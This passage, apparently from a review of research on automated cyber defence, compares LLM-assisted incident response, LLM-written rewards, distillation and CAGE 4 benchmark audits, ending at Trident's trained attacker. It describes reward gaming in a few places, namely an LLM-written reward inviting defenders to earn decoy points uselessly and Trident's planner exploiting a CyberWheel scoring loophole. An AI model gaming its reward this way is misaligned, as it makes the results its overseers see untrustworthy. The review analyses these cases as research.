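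Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to fine-tuning and partly to checking commands in the twin, but their other comparisons suggest that the checking mattered more. They tested the method of Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, which simulates recoveries but does not run them in a twin, and the IRCopilot system with their own fine-tuned model. Both recovered the network only 50% to 65% of the time, so fine-tuning without the twin gave no clear advantage over the frontier models. In a fairer test, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would also be able to try out commands in the twin.

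Gao and colleagues also measured recovery in the same emulated network that the system used to check its commands, which favoured the twin. A twin of a working network would differ from it in some respects, so a command could succeed in one and fail in the other. The twin also cannot correct a wrong judgement about which servers the attacker controls. In the attack on three servers, the language model estimated only a 58% probability that each of the two untouched servers was safe.

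#### Replaying the attack against each fix

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a record of a past attack and looks for configuration changes that would have disrupted it, so it belongs to the later, slower part of incident response. It runs on an emulated network with real firewall, switch and router software. One GPT-5.4 mini agent suggests a change, a second writes the commands and a third, the critic, reviews them, for up to five rounds. COHORT then repeats the same attack, because a command can run without errors and still fail to stop the attacker. A change succeeds if fewer of the attack's steps work than before and the compromised machine can still reach another local machine and a website.

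Frydman and colleagues ran 1,782 attempts with four attacks on three networks. They compared the full system with a version whose critic could not trigger revisions, and with a single agent that did all three jobs. The last two rows of the table show the price and time per attempt, each divided by the success rate.

| | Single agent | Separate agents, no revisions | Separate agents with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
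| Attempts that succeeded | 10.7% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Attempts that kept connections working | 92.0% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Price per attempt | $0.09 | $0.22 | $0.47 |
| Time per attempt | 60 s | 96 s | 124 s |
| Price per success | $0.84 | $0.57 | $1.01 |
| Time per success | 9.3 min | 4.1 min | 4.4 min |

Using separate roles raised the success rate the most. Adding the critic raised it further but also led to more changes that broke legitimate connections. The version without revisions used fewer resources per working change. Since COHORT tests every change, making more attempts without a critic could be a better use of the same resources.

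The replay exposed errors that the critic had missed. Changes to individual machines, such as removing an ordinary user's permission to run a tool, succeeded 63% of the time, while firewall and router rules that filtered traffic succeeded only 6%. These rules were usually well written and followed normal practice, but the attack traffic did not pass through the point where they applied, or an earlier rule had already allowed it. Failed changes to machines often blocked one program when another could do the same job. In one pattern, the agents disabled a file-search tool although the attacker could find the same files with a different program.

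The success criterion is fairly lenient, since blocking one minor step counts even if the attacker still steals the data. When Frydman and colleagues combined successive changes, the share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points and then levelled off. The two connection tests would miss most disruption to staff, such as a script that fails because the defender has disabled the tool it needs. The attack never adapts, so the results do not cover an intruder who notices the blocked program and chooses another. Engineers review each change before anyone applies it to a working network, so they may catch some of these problems.

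### Rewards written by a language model

In the second use, the language model runs only before an attack begins. The resulting defender is as fast as any other small policy, and during an incident nobody has to send logs to an outside company or wait for a model to generate text.

A language model can write the defender's reward function. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of Cyberwheel and a reward table written by human experts, and asked it to make the defender more proactive. The experts' table deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. Claude's first version awarded 20 points for it and deducted five for doing nothing. A defender can earn those 20 points even if the decoy hinders no one, which invites the kind of reward hacking described earlier. The researchers then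 asked for a version that penalised placing decoys. In that version, placing a decoy and doing nothing each lost five points at first, but doing nothing had the larger recurring penalty.

They also had Claude write tables for an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker, then trained a PPO defender on a 15-host network for each of the nine combinations of defender and attacker tables. In 95% of episodes, the attacker's first disruptive action came after the step shown below, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

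| Defender's reward table | Experts' attacker table | "Stealthy" table | "Aggressive" table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' version | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude's first version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude's second version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The paper concludes that a defender should use the experts' reward against the ordinary attacker and switch to Claude's second version against a stealthy or aggressive one. But the attacker behaved the same way in all nine cases, so the defender had no reason to switch. The attacker tables changed only how many points the defender lost for each attack step during training. The useful comparison is between 15 steps with the experts' rewards alone and 18 with the best of the eight combinations that included a table by Claude. With one experiment per combination, that difference could easily be chance.

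### Advice during training

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original reward and adds small bonuses based on a language model's advice. PPO always chooses the actions. Every ten training rounds, the program describes recent situations in which the attacker had just taken over a new host, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommends an action for each host involved. If PPO later takes the recommended action when that host is newly compromised, it gets a bonus of 0.01 points, and related actions get a smaller bonus. A wrong recommendation can add at most 0.01 points on any step. Under the published settings, a training run of 300,000 steps needs only about 13 requests to the language model.

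Martinez and colleagues compared this with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, the method that gives extra feedback without changing which policy is best. The table shows average scores over 100-step episodes at the end of training. For shaping, it gives the best of three settings.

| Benchmark and attacker | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping | Ask the Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
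| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Ask the Expert's main benefit in CAGE 2 is faster learning, as its advantage over plain PPO was larger early in training. After 100,000 steps, it scored −61.3 against B-line, compared with −89.7 for PPO, and −98.8 against Meander, compared with −139.9. By the end, the gap against Meander had shrunk to less than two points. Both of its final scores are also below those of the 2022 competition winner, which scored about −14 and −17 after much longer training.

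It is less clear that the language model caused the improvement. When its advice does not mention a newly compromised host, a hand-written rule gives the full bonus for restoring that host. Martinez and colleagues did not test this rule without the language model, and restoring newly compromised hosts is a sensible strategy in CAGE 2. Their program also uses the breakdown of the reward to identify compromised hosts, while the potential-based method had only the defender's ordinary observations. This extra information during training could explain part of the difference.

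### Distilling a language model into a small policy

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the decisions of a large one, the teacher. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026) used Cyber Risk Llama, a security model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. The student had 64,910 parameters, about 120,000 times fewer. Both played a modified version of CAGE 2 in which good play earns positive scores. The researchers first gave the teacher a more structured prompt that took it through the decision in a fixed order, which raised its average score by about 35%, to roughly 70.

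During distillation, the student takes whatever action the teacher recommends. After each step, training reduces the loss

L = −log π(a_teacher | s)

where π(a_teacher | s) is the probability that the student would have given to the teacher's action in situation s. If the student gave it a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 90% it is about 0.1. The reward plays no part. After 240 episodes, or roughly 7,700 decisions by the teacher, the student acts alone.

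The student matched its teacher and did better than PPO trained from scratch. When Tholl and colleagues continued the PPO training for 50,000 episodes, some runs overtook the student. The PPO average rose above the student's at times after episode 23,000 but never stayed there. The student's results also varied much less from run to run.

They repeated the experiment on nine networks with 4 to 12 hosts, distilling a new student for each. PPO overtook the student after about 700 episodes on the seven-host network, and roughly matched it within about 1,250 episodes on the networks with five, six, eight and nine hosts. On small networks, distillation mostly saved training time. The experiment tested whether the procedure works on different networks, but not whether one student can defend a network it was not trained on.

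Tholl and colleagues also tried to improve on the teacher by letting the student continue learning from the reward. The student's performance fell to the level of ordinary PPO, and none of seven remedies consistently raised it above the teacher's. The researchers suggest that the reward favours a different policy from the teacher's. But they measured performance by that same reward, and the teacher's policy earned more of it than the one PPO produced. Training that successfully maximised the reward would have kept the teacher's policy or found a better one, so the decline looks more like a failure of PPO training than a conflict between the reward and good defence.

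Copying also passes on the teacher's mistakes, as Tholl and colleagues point out. The student learns the teacher's choices but not the ability to read a new kind of log or follow a changed instruction, so a different network or set of actions may require another round of distillation. Stronger teachers could produce better small defenders by the same method, but results from an 8-billion-parameter teacher are not enough to estimate how much better.

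### Synthetic attack data

Before language models became common, security researchers often used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces artificial examples, such as records of network traffic, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers have few real examples of rare attacks, so they add the generator's output to the training data for intrusion detectors.

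This kind of data can improve detection, but a defender cannot learn how to respond from it alone. A traffic record shows what an attack looks like but does not show what would have happened if the defender had isolated a server halfway through. A generator that imitates recorded traffic has the same limitation, however realistic its output.

A generative model becomes useful for response when its predictions are part of a plan. The in-context agent from Gao and colleagues generates the alerts it expects under a suspected attack tactic and compares them with the real ones. Its predictions were fairly accurate for common attacks, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88 (F1 combines missed and false predictions, and 1 is perfect). The score for normal activity was only 0.57, because false alarms follow no clear pattern. Comparing predicted and real alerts also contributed less to the agent's recovery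 times than any other part of its design.

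## How the methods compare and what a benchmark score measures

Trained policies, planners and language models do their computing at different times and need different information beforehand. The table gives typical figures from published experiments. The experiments used different tasks and computers, so a twofold difference between rows means little, but some rows differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

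| Method | Needed in advance | Preparation | Time per decision | On a changed network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Someone who knows the network and the likely attacks | Writing and testing | Negligible | A Restore-only rule scored within a few percent of its original result | None |
| PPO with one input slot per host | Simulator and attacker | 300 or 2,000 minutes for Cardiff's CAGE 2 policy, depending on the paper | 0.0001 s | Average fell from about −14 to −429 | None |
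| Graph-based PPO (KEEP) | Simulator and attacker | About 40,000 episodes in CAGE 4 | 0.01 s | Almost unaffected by reordered hosts, worse with eight extra ones | None |
| Equilibrium thresholds (T-FP) | Alert rates, and both sides' options and aims | 5 hours | Negligible | Needs new alert measurements and new training | At equilibrium, limits losses to any attacker in the model |
| Policies trained against a growing pool of opponents | Simulator in which both sides can learn | About two days for a 12-step game | Same as the policies in the pool | Same as the policies in the pool | Equilibrium under double oracle, if every best response is exact |
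| Tree search with causal pruning | Simulator and causal graph | None | 0.05 to 30 s | Reported score unchanged, but possibly copied from the original network | Best action, with exact pruning and unlimited computing |
| Rollout | Model of network and attacker, and a base policy | 8.5 minutes | 0.01 to 15 s | Adapts once someone corrects the model | No worse than its base policy, if its loss estimates are exact |
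| Language model choosing actions | Written description of the network and actions | None, or fine-tuning on past incidents | 0.9 s (GPT-4o-mini) to 4 minutes (with lookahead) | Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with 1,010 hosts as with 15 | With lookahead, a conditional limit on hallucinated actions |

Every guarantee in the last column depends on a condition that no experiment fully met, such as an exact model, exact best responses or unlimited computing. Engineers can still use these conditions to decide what to check. With T-FP, for example, the main concern is that an organisation's model may leave out some attack options.

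Extra time per decision helps much more on some tasks than on others. In Hammar and colleagues' CAGE 2 experiments, pruned search against Meander over 30 steps scored −5.73 with 0.05 seconds per decision and −5.70 with 30 seconds. Against B-line over 100 steps, the same increase in time improved the score from −25.1 to −13.3. Hammar and colleagues also warn that the method depends on knowing the network's causal structure. Without that knowledge, the defender has to use unpruned search, which is much weaker.

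### Where hand-written rules match learned defenders

CAGE 2 is a poor test of hand-written rules. Wolk and colleagues describe just one rule-based defender among the organisers' baselines, and it used only the Restore action. Every entry except the search-based one used neural networks. Two of the top four entries added rules to trained policies, but rules were not essential for a high score. Kiely and colleagues report that the third-placed entry, which used hierarchical PPO, averaged −12.8 against B-line and −17.7 against Meander over 100 steps. The fourth-placed entry, which used hierarchical PPO with rules, averaged −12.9 and −17.6 in the same tests.

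In CAGE 4, hand-written rules did better than learning. The winning rule-based entry scored −113.81, while KEEP, a learned entry, scored −193.68 and came fifth of 14. H-MARL Expert, which combines learned policies with hand-written rules, would have come third.

The best learned defenders and the rules also share some components. According to Rice and colleagues, the winning team kept a flag on each suspicious host until it had used Remove or Restore there, much like H-MARL's stored record of alerts. HC-MARL, another hierarchical team from 2026, uses signs of compromise to restrict its defenders' choice of actions. It scored −146.2 with this filter and −388.5 without it. Rice and colleagues point out that the filter accounts for all of HC-MARL's lead over the defenders in its comparison. HC-MARL's developers did not report how much the hierarchy adds beyond the filter.

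The people who wrote the winning rules had the advantage of documentation for the simulator and its scripted attacker, whereas defenders of a working network have no such description of the intruder. None of the four teams ranked above KEEP released its code, so other researchers cannot easily test those rules under different conditions. Later papers use KEEP and H-MARL for comparison because these are the two CAGE 4 defenders that anyone can download and run.

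### Scores from CAGE 4

The next table contains only CAGE 4 scores. Rows with the same letter come from the same evaluation, so their scores can fairly be compared if the gap is larger than the noise. A dash means that no other row in the table comes from the same evaluation.

| Defender | Score | Attacker | Episodes | Source | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, hand-written rules | −113.81 | Standard script | 100 | Competition results, in Rice and colleagues | A |
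| Second place, hand-written rules | −118.46 | Standard script | 100 | Competition results, in Rice and colleagues | A |
| KEEP, fifth place | −193.68 | Standard script | 100 | Competition results, in Rice and colleagues | A |
| H-MARL Expert, run again | −136.43 | Standard script | 100 | Rice and colleagues | B |
| KEEP, run again | −187.32 | Standard script | 100 | Rice and colleagues | B |
| No action, run again | −6,592.68 | Standard script | 100 | Rice and colleagues | B |
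| KEEP, retrained with new messages | −493 | Five scripts | 2 per script | Castro and colleagues | C |
| GPT-4o-mini team | −2,547 | Five scripts | 2 per script | Castro and colleagues | C |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | Standard script | 100 | Singh and colleagues | – |
| ACDZero, trained with search | −150.03 | Standard script | 100 | Li and colleagues | – |
| HC-MARL, three levels | −146.2 | Standard script | 10 test runs | Rice and colleagues | – |

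HC-MARL has seven defenders at its lowest level, one per subnet, while the standard scenario has five. Its developers also compared it with H-MARL Meta, the version with a learned master, which scored about −182. HC-MARL would have scored worse than H-MARL Expert, which they did not use in the comparison.

ACDZero's evaluation matches the official one more closely, but the paper compares its own run with KEEP's score from the competition. It reports a standard deviation of 21.07 across episodes for KEEP. Rice and colleagues ran the released version of KEEP four times and found standard deviations between 49 and 83.

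CAGE 2 has similar problems, even though its organisers reported scores more fully. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* trains a separate policy for each attacker and compares the results with Cardiff's published scores, although Cardiff's entry had a harder task because it had to identify which attacker it faced.

### Running the same defender twice

In a November 2026 audit, Rice and colleagues examined what a CAGE 4 score measures. They first tried to reproduce the published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert using the released versions. Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34 (95% interval −202.61 to −180.07) and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (95% interval −140.61 to −122.08). Both published scores lie inside these intervals, so the defenders perform as their developers reported.

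The intervals are about 20 points wide, however, and only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. Much of this uncertainty comes from the random draws that policies such as KEEP make when they choose actions. The official evaluation program fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for these draws, so the same command can give a different score each time. One early action can change what the attacker and the users do for the rest of the episode.

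For KEEP, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same episode was 59.4 points, and the standard deviation between episodes, with this noise removed, was 21.0. The repeated draws therefore account for 88.9% of the variance. A few extreme episodes raise that share, but it is still 72% without the five most variable ones. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes is

√(59.4² + 21.0²) ÷ √100 ≈ 6.3 points

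If two entries are both this noisy, the standard error of the difference between them is 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 points, and a gap of 4.65 points is about half of that. Each entry would need roughly 1,400 episodes for a gap that small to exceed the usual 95% margin. The top two CAGE 4 entries may have been less noisy than KEEP, since a hand-written rule need not choose at random, but the organisers did not publish enough detail to tell.

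A policy's score also depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22 on the same episodes. Evaluators do not report which method they used for published scores.

Papers also differ in what they report after a plus-or-minus sign. Some give the spread between episodes, which is typically tens of points. Trident, a 2026 framework for attacking trained defenders, gives the spread between the averages of three runs of 500 episodes each, which is 1.42 points for KEEP. A reader who took these for the same quantity would greatly overestimate the precision of Trident's measurements.

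### Actions that the simulator drops

According to CAGE 4's documentation, a defender should wait for its current action to finish before sending another. If it sends one early, the simulator silently discards it and records Sleep for that step. The organisers intended this, but the standard observation does not show whether a defender is busy, so a developer who relies on that observation has to track how long each action takes.

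KEEP and H-MARL take the missing information from elsewhere in the simulator, and their defenders are programmed to wait. Castro and colleagues' language models had no option to wait, so the simulator would have dropped any request they made to analyse a host while a decoy was still starting. Counts of the actions a model requested can therefore differ widely from counts of the actions it carried out.

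Dropped actions can also lower the score, because the simulator deducts one point for every Restore a defender requests, even when the simulator discards the request. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues switched off only the waiting rule in both released defenders. The table shows the defenders' scores with and without the rule, and how much of each original score comes from the Restore deduction.

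| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with waiting rule | −187.32 | −136.43 | 50.89 |
| Part due to the Restore charge | −77.46 | −37.20 | 40.26 |
| Everything else | −109.86 | −99.23 | 10.63 |
| Score without waiting rule | −286.90 | −282.41 | 4.49 |

Removing H-MARL's waiting rule did not change the actions it carried out in any of the 100 episodes. Its loss more than doubled only because it requested another 146 Restores per episode, none of which ran. KEEP lost about 100 points more, almost all for the same reason. A few lines of code around a policy can therefore affect the score more than the difference between the two policies.

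### The charge for each Restore

The undocumented penalty for Restore accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The remaining 10.6 points are less than the largest difference between two runs of KEEP on the same 100 episodes, which was 14.9 points.

Still, H-MARL restores half as many machines, which is a real benefit if each Restore interrupts somebody's work. But the reward already deducts points when a user cannot work on a machine that is being restored. A comment in the simulator's code describes the extra point as a penalty for downtime, so the score appears to count the same harm twice. An organisation might reasonably give downtime more or less weight, but it can do that only if researchers report the number of Restores separately.

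Rice and colleagues also tested a rule that used knowledge of which machines were compromised. The rule restored a compromised host whenever a defender had one, and otherwise KEEP chose the action. It scored −520.29 when it sent orders without waiting for the defender to be free, and −192.84 when it waited. The defenders carried out identical actions in both cases, and the 327-point difference came entirely from the penalty for dropped orders.

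The waiting version was 5.5 points behind KEEP alone, with an interval from 21.3 points behind to 10.1 ahead. This is weak evidence that a rule can match KEEP, because the rule had information that no real defender has and KEEP still made many of the decisions. It is better evidence about the reward, because the rule gained 31.4 points on everything except the charge by making more accurate Restores, but lost 36.9 points to the charge by making more of them.

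The one-point penalty for each Restore also casts doubt on HC-MARL's score. In tests where people set its top-level guidance by hand, its defenders carried out about 230 Restores per episode. The penalties for these alone would exceed its reported loss of 146.2 points, so either its scored runs used Restore much less often or its reward left out the penalty.

#### Measuring whether a Restore was justified

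Some papers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct. The result depends on what counts as correct. 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were applied to machines that were actually compromised. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the machine has an earlier, unresolved alert, the share rises to 71.6%.

ACDZero reports a precision of 61% for KEEP and 71% for its own defender but does not state what it counts as correct, so these figures do not show which defender chooses its targets better. Precision also does not count the machines a defender fails to restore, so a defender could score well by acting only in the most obvious cases.

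### Differences between training runs

Repeated evaluation of one trained defender measures how much its score varies by chance. Training the same program again can produce a much better or worse defender. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, each time to the point where, according to a comment in its code, improvement stops. The three defenders averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97 over four evaluations each. These averages differ by up to 127 points, far more than the noise in evaluating any one defender. Two defenders were still improving when training ended, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly each one learned.

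These runs used a repaired version of the training program because the published one was hard to reproduce. The published program generates 25 episodes before each update but learns from only five of them. It also starts all its simulated networks from the same random seed, so a whole training run uses a single layout. Nobody outside the project knows how the released version of KEEP was trained or selected. One of the three new runs matched the released version's score, which shows that the repaired program can reach that level but not how often it does.

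The same experiments show that a short training run can favour the version of a method that ends up worse. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its waiting rule, using four seeds for each. After 100 updates, the version without the rule was ahead in all four pairs, by an average of 1,213 points. After 200 updates it was behind in all four, and after 400 it trailed by an average of 250 points.

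McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar pattern in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2. They trained 20 defenders with each of four PPO settings. After 2.5 million steps, defenders trained with two of the settings had largely stopped improving, while the others were still improving and varied more. After 500,000 steps, one setting looked second best by the top of its confidence interval, although its average was lower. They recommend at least five training runs per method, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

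### What a published score should disclose

Rice and colleagues read five sets of results that researchers published between 2024 and 2026, including the competition's own. None gave enough information to show that its scores were comparable. They ask future papers to state five things:

- **The exact defender:** which version of the code and which trained weights produced the score, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retrained copy.
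- **Sampling and spread:** how the policy chose its actions, the random seeds for the network and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any plus-or-minus figure refers to.
- **Criterion and scenario:** what the evaluators scored, by what rule and on which network. A precision figure also needs a definition of a correct action.
- **The attacker:** which attacking program the defender faced, since a ranking against one attacker may not hold against another.
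- **Counting:** whether action counts refer to requests or to actions that ran, how many Restores there were of each kind, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

Most of this can be reported in one paragraph. CAGE 2's organisers reported part of it in 2022, including the random seed and a 95% interval from 1,000 episodes in each setting. The CAGE 4 results page gives one average per entry.

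Other faults require changes to the software. The official program does not save the reward or the true state of the network at each step, so nobody can tell from its records which decisions lost points. It also adds up the rewards reported by each entrant's own code, so an entrant could alter its score, though Rice and colleagues do not report that anyone did.

Fixing a benchmark can make new results impossible to compare with old ones. When a user reported in 2024 that the simulator did not always track the penalty for the Restore action, the organisers replied that they would probably leave the code alone for this reason. Releasing the fix as a numbered new version would avoid the problem if researchers reran the main defenders on it, but they can do that only for defenders whose code is public.

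The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders, so it does not show that other simulators have the same faults. CAGE 2, for instance, cannot drop actions in this way because every action in it finishes in one step.

### How common the problems are

Many of these weaknesses also appear in other security research that uses deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. They selected these from 1,603 papers, keeping those from leading venues or with many citations. Two reviewers judged each paper separately. They agreed 81.5% of the time and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear.

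Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. That average includes partial cases, such as a paper that discusses a problem without dealing with it. The average for clear cases alone, calculated from the published figures, is about 3.0. The table shows the rates most relevant to automated defence.

| Pitfall | Clear cases | Clear and partial cases |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 42.4% | 71.2% |
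| Missing training settings | 31.8% | 68.2% |
| No proper analysis of variation between training runs | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| No allowance for attackers or systems that change | 34.9% | 54.5% |
| Gains that may come from the setup and not from learning | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| No full justification for using deep reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 43.9% |
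| Oversimplified test environment | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Part of an agent's setup, such as HC-MARL's action filter, can produce gains that look like learning. To separate the effect of the setup from that of learning, McFadden and colleagues recommend testing an agent that chooses at random from the same actions, and giving competing methods the same information and abilities. In their experiment on disguising malware, random choices achieved much of the trained agent's success. The equivalent test for HC-MARL would use a team that chose at random from the filtered actions.

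These percentages describe the wider field better than they describe automated cyber defence, the subject of only seven of the 66 papers. Most of the others are about topics such as disguising malware, detecting intrusions and testing software for flaws. McFadden and colleagues publish only combined totals, so readers cannot calculate separate rates for the seven. They also excluded multi-agent systems, game theory without deep reinforcement learning, and learning methods that store values in a table, so the review does not cover the defender teams built for CAGE 4 or equilibrium methods such as T-FP.

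## How trained defenders fare against adaptive attackers

McFadden and colleagues found that papers on security agents that overlooked changing conditions usually did so because they assumed a fixed attacker. Real intruders change their methods when a defence stops them, and AI is making this easier. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Finding flaws is only one part of an intrusion, but an attacker with such a model could try another route whenever one failed, without needing a skilled person for each attempt. A defender's score against a single scripted attack is a poor guide to how well it would handle such an attacker.

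Researchers have tested defenders whose policies were fixed after training against attackers that differ to varying degrees from the scripted attacker used in training. Some researchers used a different script, some changed the probabilities in the same script, and some trained an attacker to beat a particular defender.

### Another script or another order of moves

McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2, against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two. They then tested each defender against all three.

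| Trained against | Score against B-line | Against Meander | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on B-line lost more than five times as much to Meander as to B-line. Training on the mixture reduced the loss to Meander from 104 points to 79, but doubled the loss to B-line. Against the mixture, the defender trained on it was only 1.2 points ahead of the one trained on B-line alone, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Its worst result was no better than that of the defender trained on Meander. McFadden and colleagues conclude that varied training reduces the damage from a change of attacker. In this test, that was true for Meander, the unfamiliar script, but the defender did worse against B-line, the familiar one.

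The CAGE 2 winner did well against both scripts by using a specialist for each. But its heavy losses to a slowed-down Meander show that it depended on recognising those two scripts.

McFadden and colleagues also changed which side moves first within each step.

| Order in training | Attacker first in the test | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
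| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first lost four times as much when the attacker moved first. This is probably because the attacker gets one more move before the defender's response takes effect, which can be enough to turn user-level access into root access. Training with the attacker always moving first worked better than training with a random order in two of the three tests, and almost as well in the third. Designers who do not know how quickly attackers will move may therefore do better to train the defender against an attacker who always moves first than to randomise the order.

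### The same script with new probabilities

Rice and colleagues kept the actions of CAGE 4's standard attacker but rewrote most of its probability table by hand to make it concentrate on doing damage. The new attacker exploits a scanned host 80% of the time, whereas the standard one does so 50% of the time if it has yet to map the host's subnet. Once the new attacker has root access on a host in an unmapped subnet, it spends 5% of its actions there on further mapping, down from 50%, and the rest on stopping or degrading services. The standard attacker picks its next host at random, while the new one gives 64% of the weight to hosts where it already has root.

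Although the attacker had no new abilities, KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both defenders' losses were about six times as large as before.

Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against intermediate versions, which show what caused the damage.

| Attacker | Weight on hosts it already controls | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random choice of host | −187 |
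| New action probabilities | Random choice of host | −317 |
| New action probabilities | 4% | −325 |
| New action probabilities | 16% | −539 |
| New action probabilities | 32% | −773 |
| New action probabilities | 48% | −928 |
| New action probabilities | 64% | −1,116 |

The new action probabilities alone added about 129 points to the loss, and the attacker's preference for hosts it already controlled added another 799. The standard attacker moves on after gaining root, so a defender that is slow to clean a machine often avoids the penalty. The rewritten attacker returns to the machine, and the slow defender incurs the penalty.

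An unfamiliar attacker is not always harder to defend against. KEEP also faced eight scripted variants from the Trident framework, six of which concentrate on one part of the network. It scored between −99 and −206 against them, and did better against seven than against the standard attacker. How much an attacker differs from the standard one matters less than whether the difference leads it to something that the defender handles badly or the scoring rules penalise heavily.

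#### How much of the loss was avoidable

A more damaging attacker would raise any defender's losses, even a perfect one's, so a sixfold increase does not by itself show that a policy is brittle. For comparison, Rice and colleagues wrote a simple defender that could see which machines were really compromised. It restored each of them, at most once every 30 steps, and scored −274.88 against the damaging attacker. If they had matched that score, KEEP would have avoided about 841 of the 1,116 points it lost (75%), and H-MARL Expert about 568 of its 843 (67%). Rice and colleagues stress that this defender is a reference point, not an upper limit on performance. A better policy with the same knowledge could also remove malware and block traffic.

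They also gave each trained defender a helper that knew the true state of the network. The helper could order each of the five agents to run Restore on a compromised machine at most once every 32 steps, and it waited until the agent was free.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Damaging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP alone | −187 | −1,116 |
| KEEP with helper | −175 | −491 |
| H-MARL Expert alone | −136 | −843 |
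| H-MARL Expert with helper | −133 | −428 |

Perfect knowledge improved scores by at most about 12 points against the standard attacker, but by hundreds against the damaging one. Developers who trained and tested against the standard attacker therefore had little reason to make their defenders quicker at finding and clearing compromised machines, the weakness that the damaging attacker exposed.

However, no working defender has a helper like this, and CAGE 4's alerts are a poor substitute. Rice and colleagues compared two versions of another helper, each allowed 77 interventions per episode. Against the damaging attacker, KEEP scored −874 with the version that saw the true state but only −1,081 with the version that relied on past alerts. The second score was 35 points better than KEEP's alone, but repeated runs of KEEP alone differed by up to 89 points. The alert-based helper's list of suspicious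 machines covered about half of the compromises, and only 28% of its entries were correct at any given time. Both helpers sent orders without waiting, so the simulator dropped many of them, and a method that weighed the alerts more carefully might do better. Still, a defender would have needed better sensors to avoid some of the 75%.

Some evidence suggests that a simple rule would have coped better than the trained policies. One of Rice and colleagues' control programs analysed a host after one alert and restored it after a second alert or confirmed malware. With the first helper, it scored −373 against the damaging attacker, better than both trained defenders with the same help. They did not report how the rule performs without the helper, so this does not show that hand-written defenders are more robust.

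Further training against the damaging attacker helped KEEP only a little. Three continued runs gained an average of 26, 72 and 109 points, a small part of the loss. Against the version with a 32% weight, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124. In CAGE 2, retraining by Potteiger and colleagues had removed most of the damage, so adversarial training that works in one benchmark may not work in another.

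### An attacker trained for each defender

Trident, published in August 2026, goes further by training an attacker to beat each defender. Asking a language model for every move would be slow, so Masukawa and colleagues have it write a strategy for a whole episode in advance:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack into a short account.
2. A planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the account and proposes a strategy.
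3. A coding model turns the strategy into a program, which replaces the parts of the simulator's scripted attacker that choose targets and, in CAGE 4, actions.
4. The program plays a full episode against the frozen defender, and another program scores the resulting log.

Only the planner learns. For each account it writes eight strategies, and training makes the better ones more likely. The advantage of strategy i is

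Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the eight scores)

where rᵢ is its score. If four strategies score 10 and four score 20, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation 5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The method limits each update much as PPO does, but the group's average takes the place of a critic.

The score rewards progress through the stages of an attack and deducts points for failed or invalid actions. It does not use the defender's reward, but its correlation with that reward in CAGE 4 was between −0.87 and −0.94. It heavily penalises programs that try to read hidden information, such as which services are decoys. In CyberWheel, the other simulator, the planner at first exploited a loophole. The attacker earned points for disrupting decoys and the defender earned points for fooling the attacker, so both scores rose together until Masukawa and colleagues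 penalised contact with decoys.

The attacker adapts to the defender over many training episodes. Within each episode, it follows a prewritten program that can react to events only through rules, such as abandoning a target after repeated failures.

#### Results

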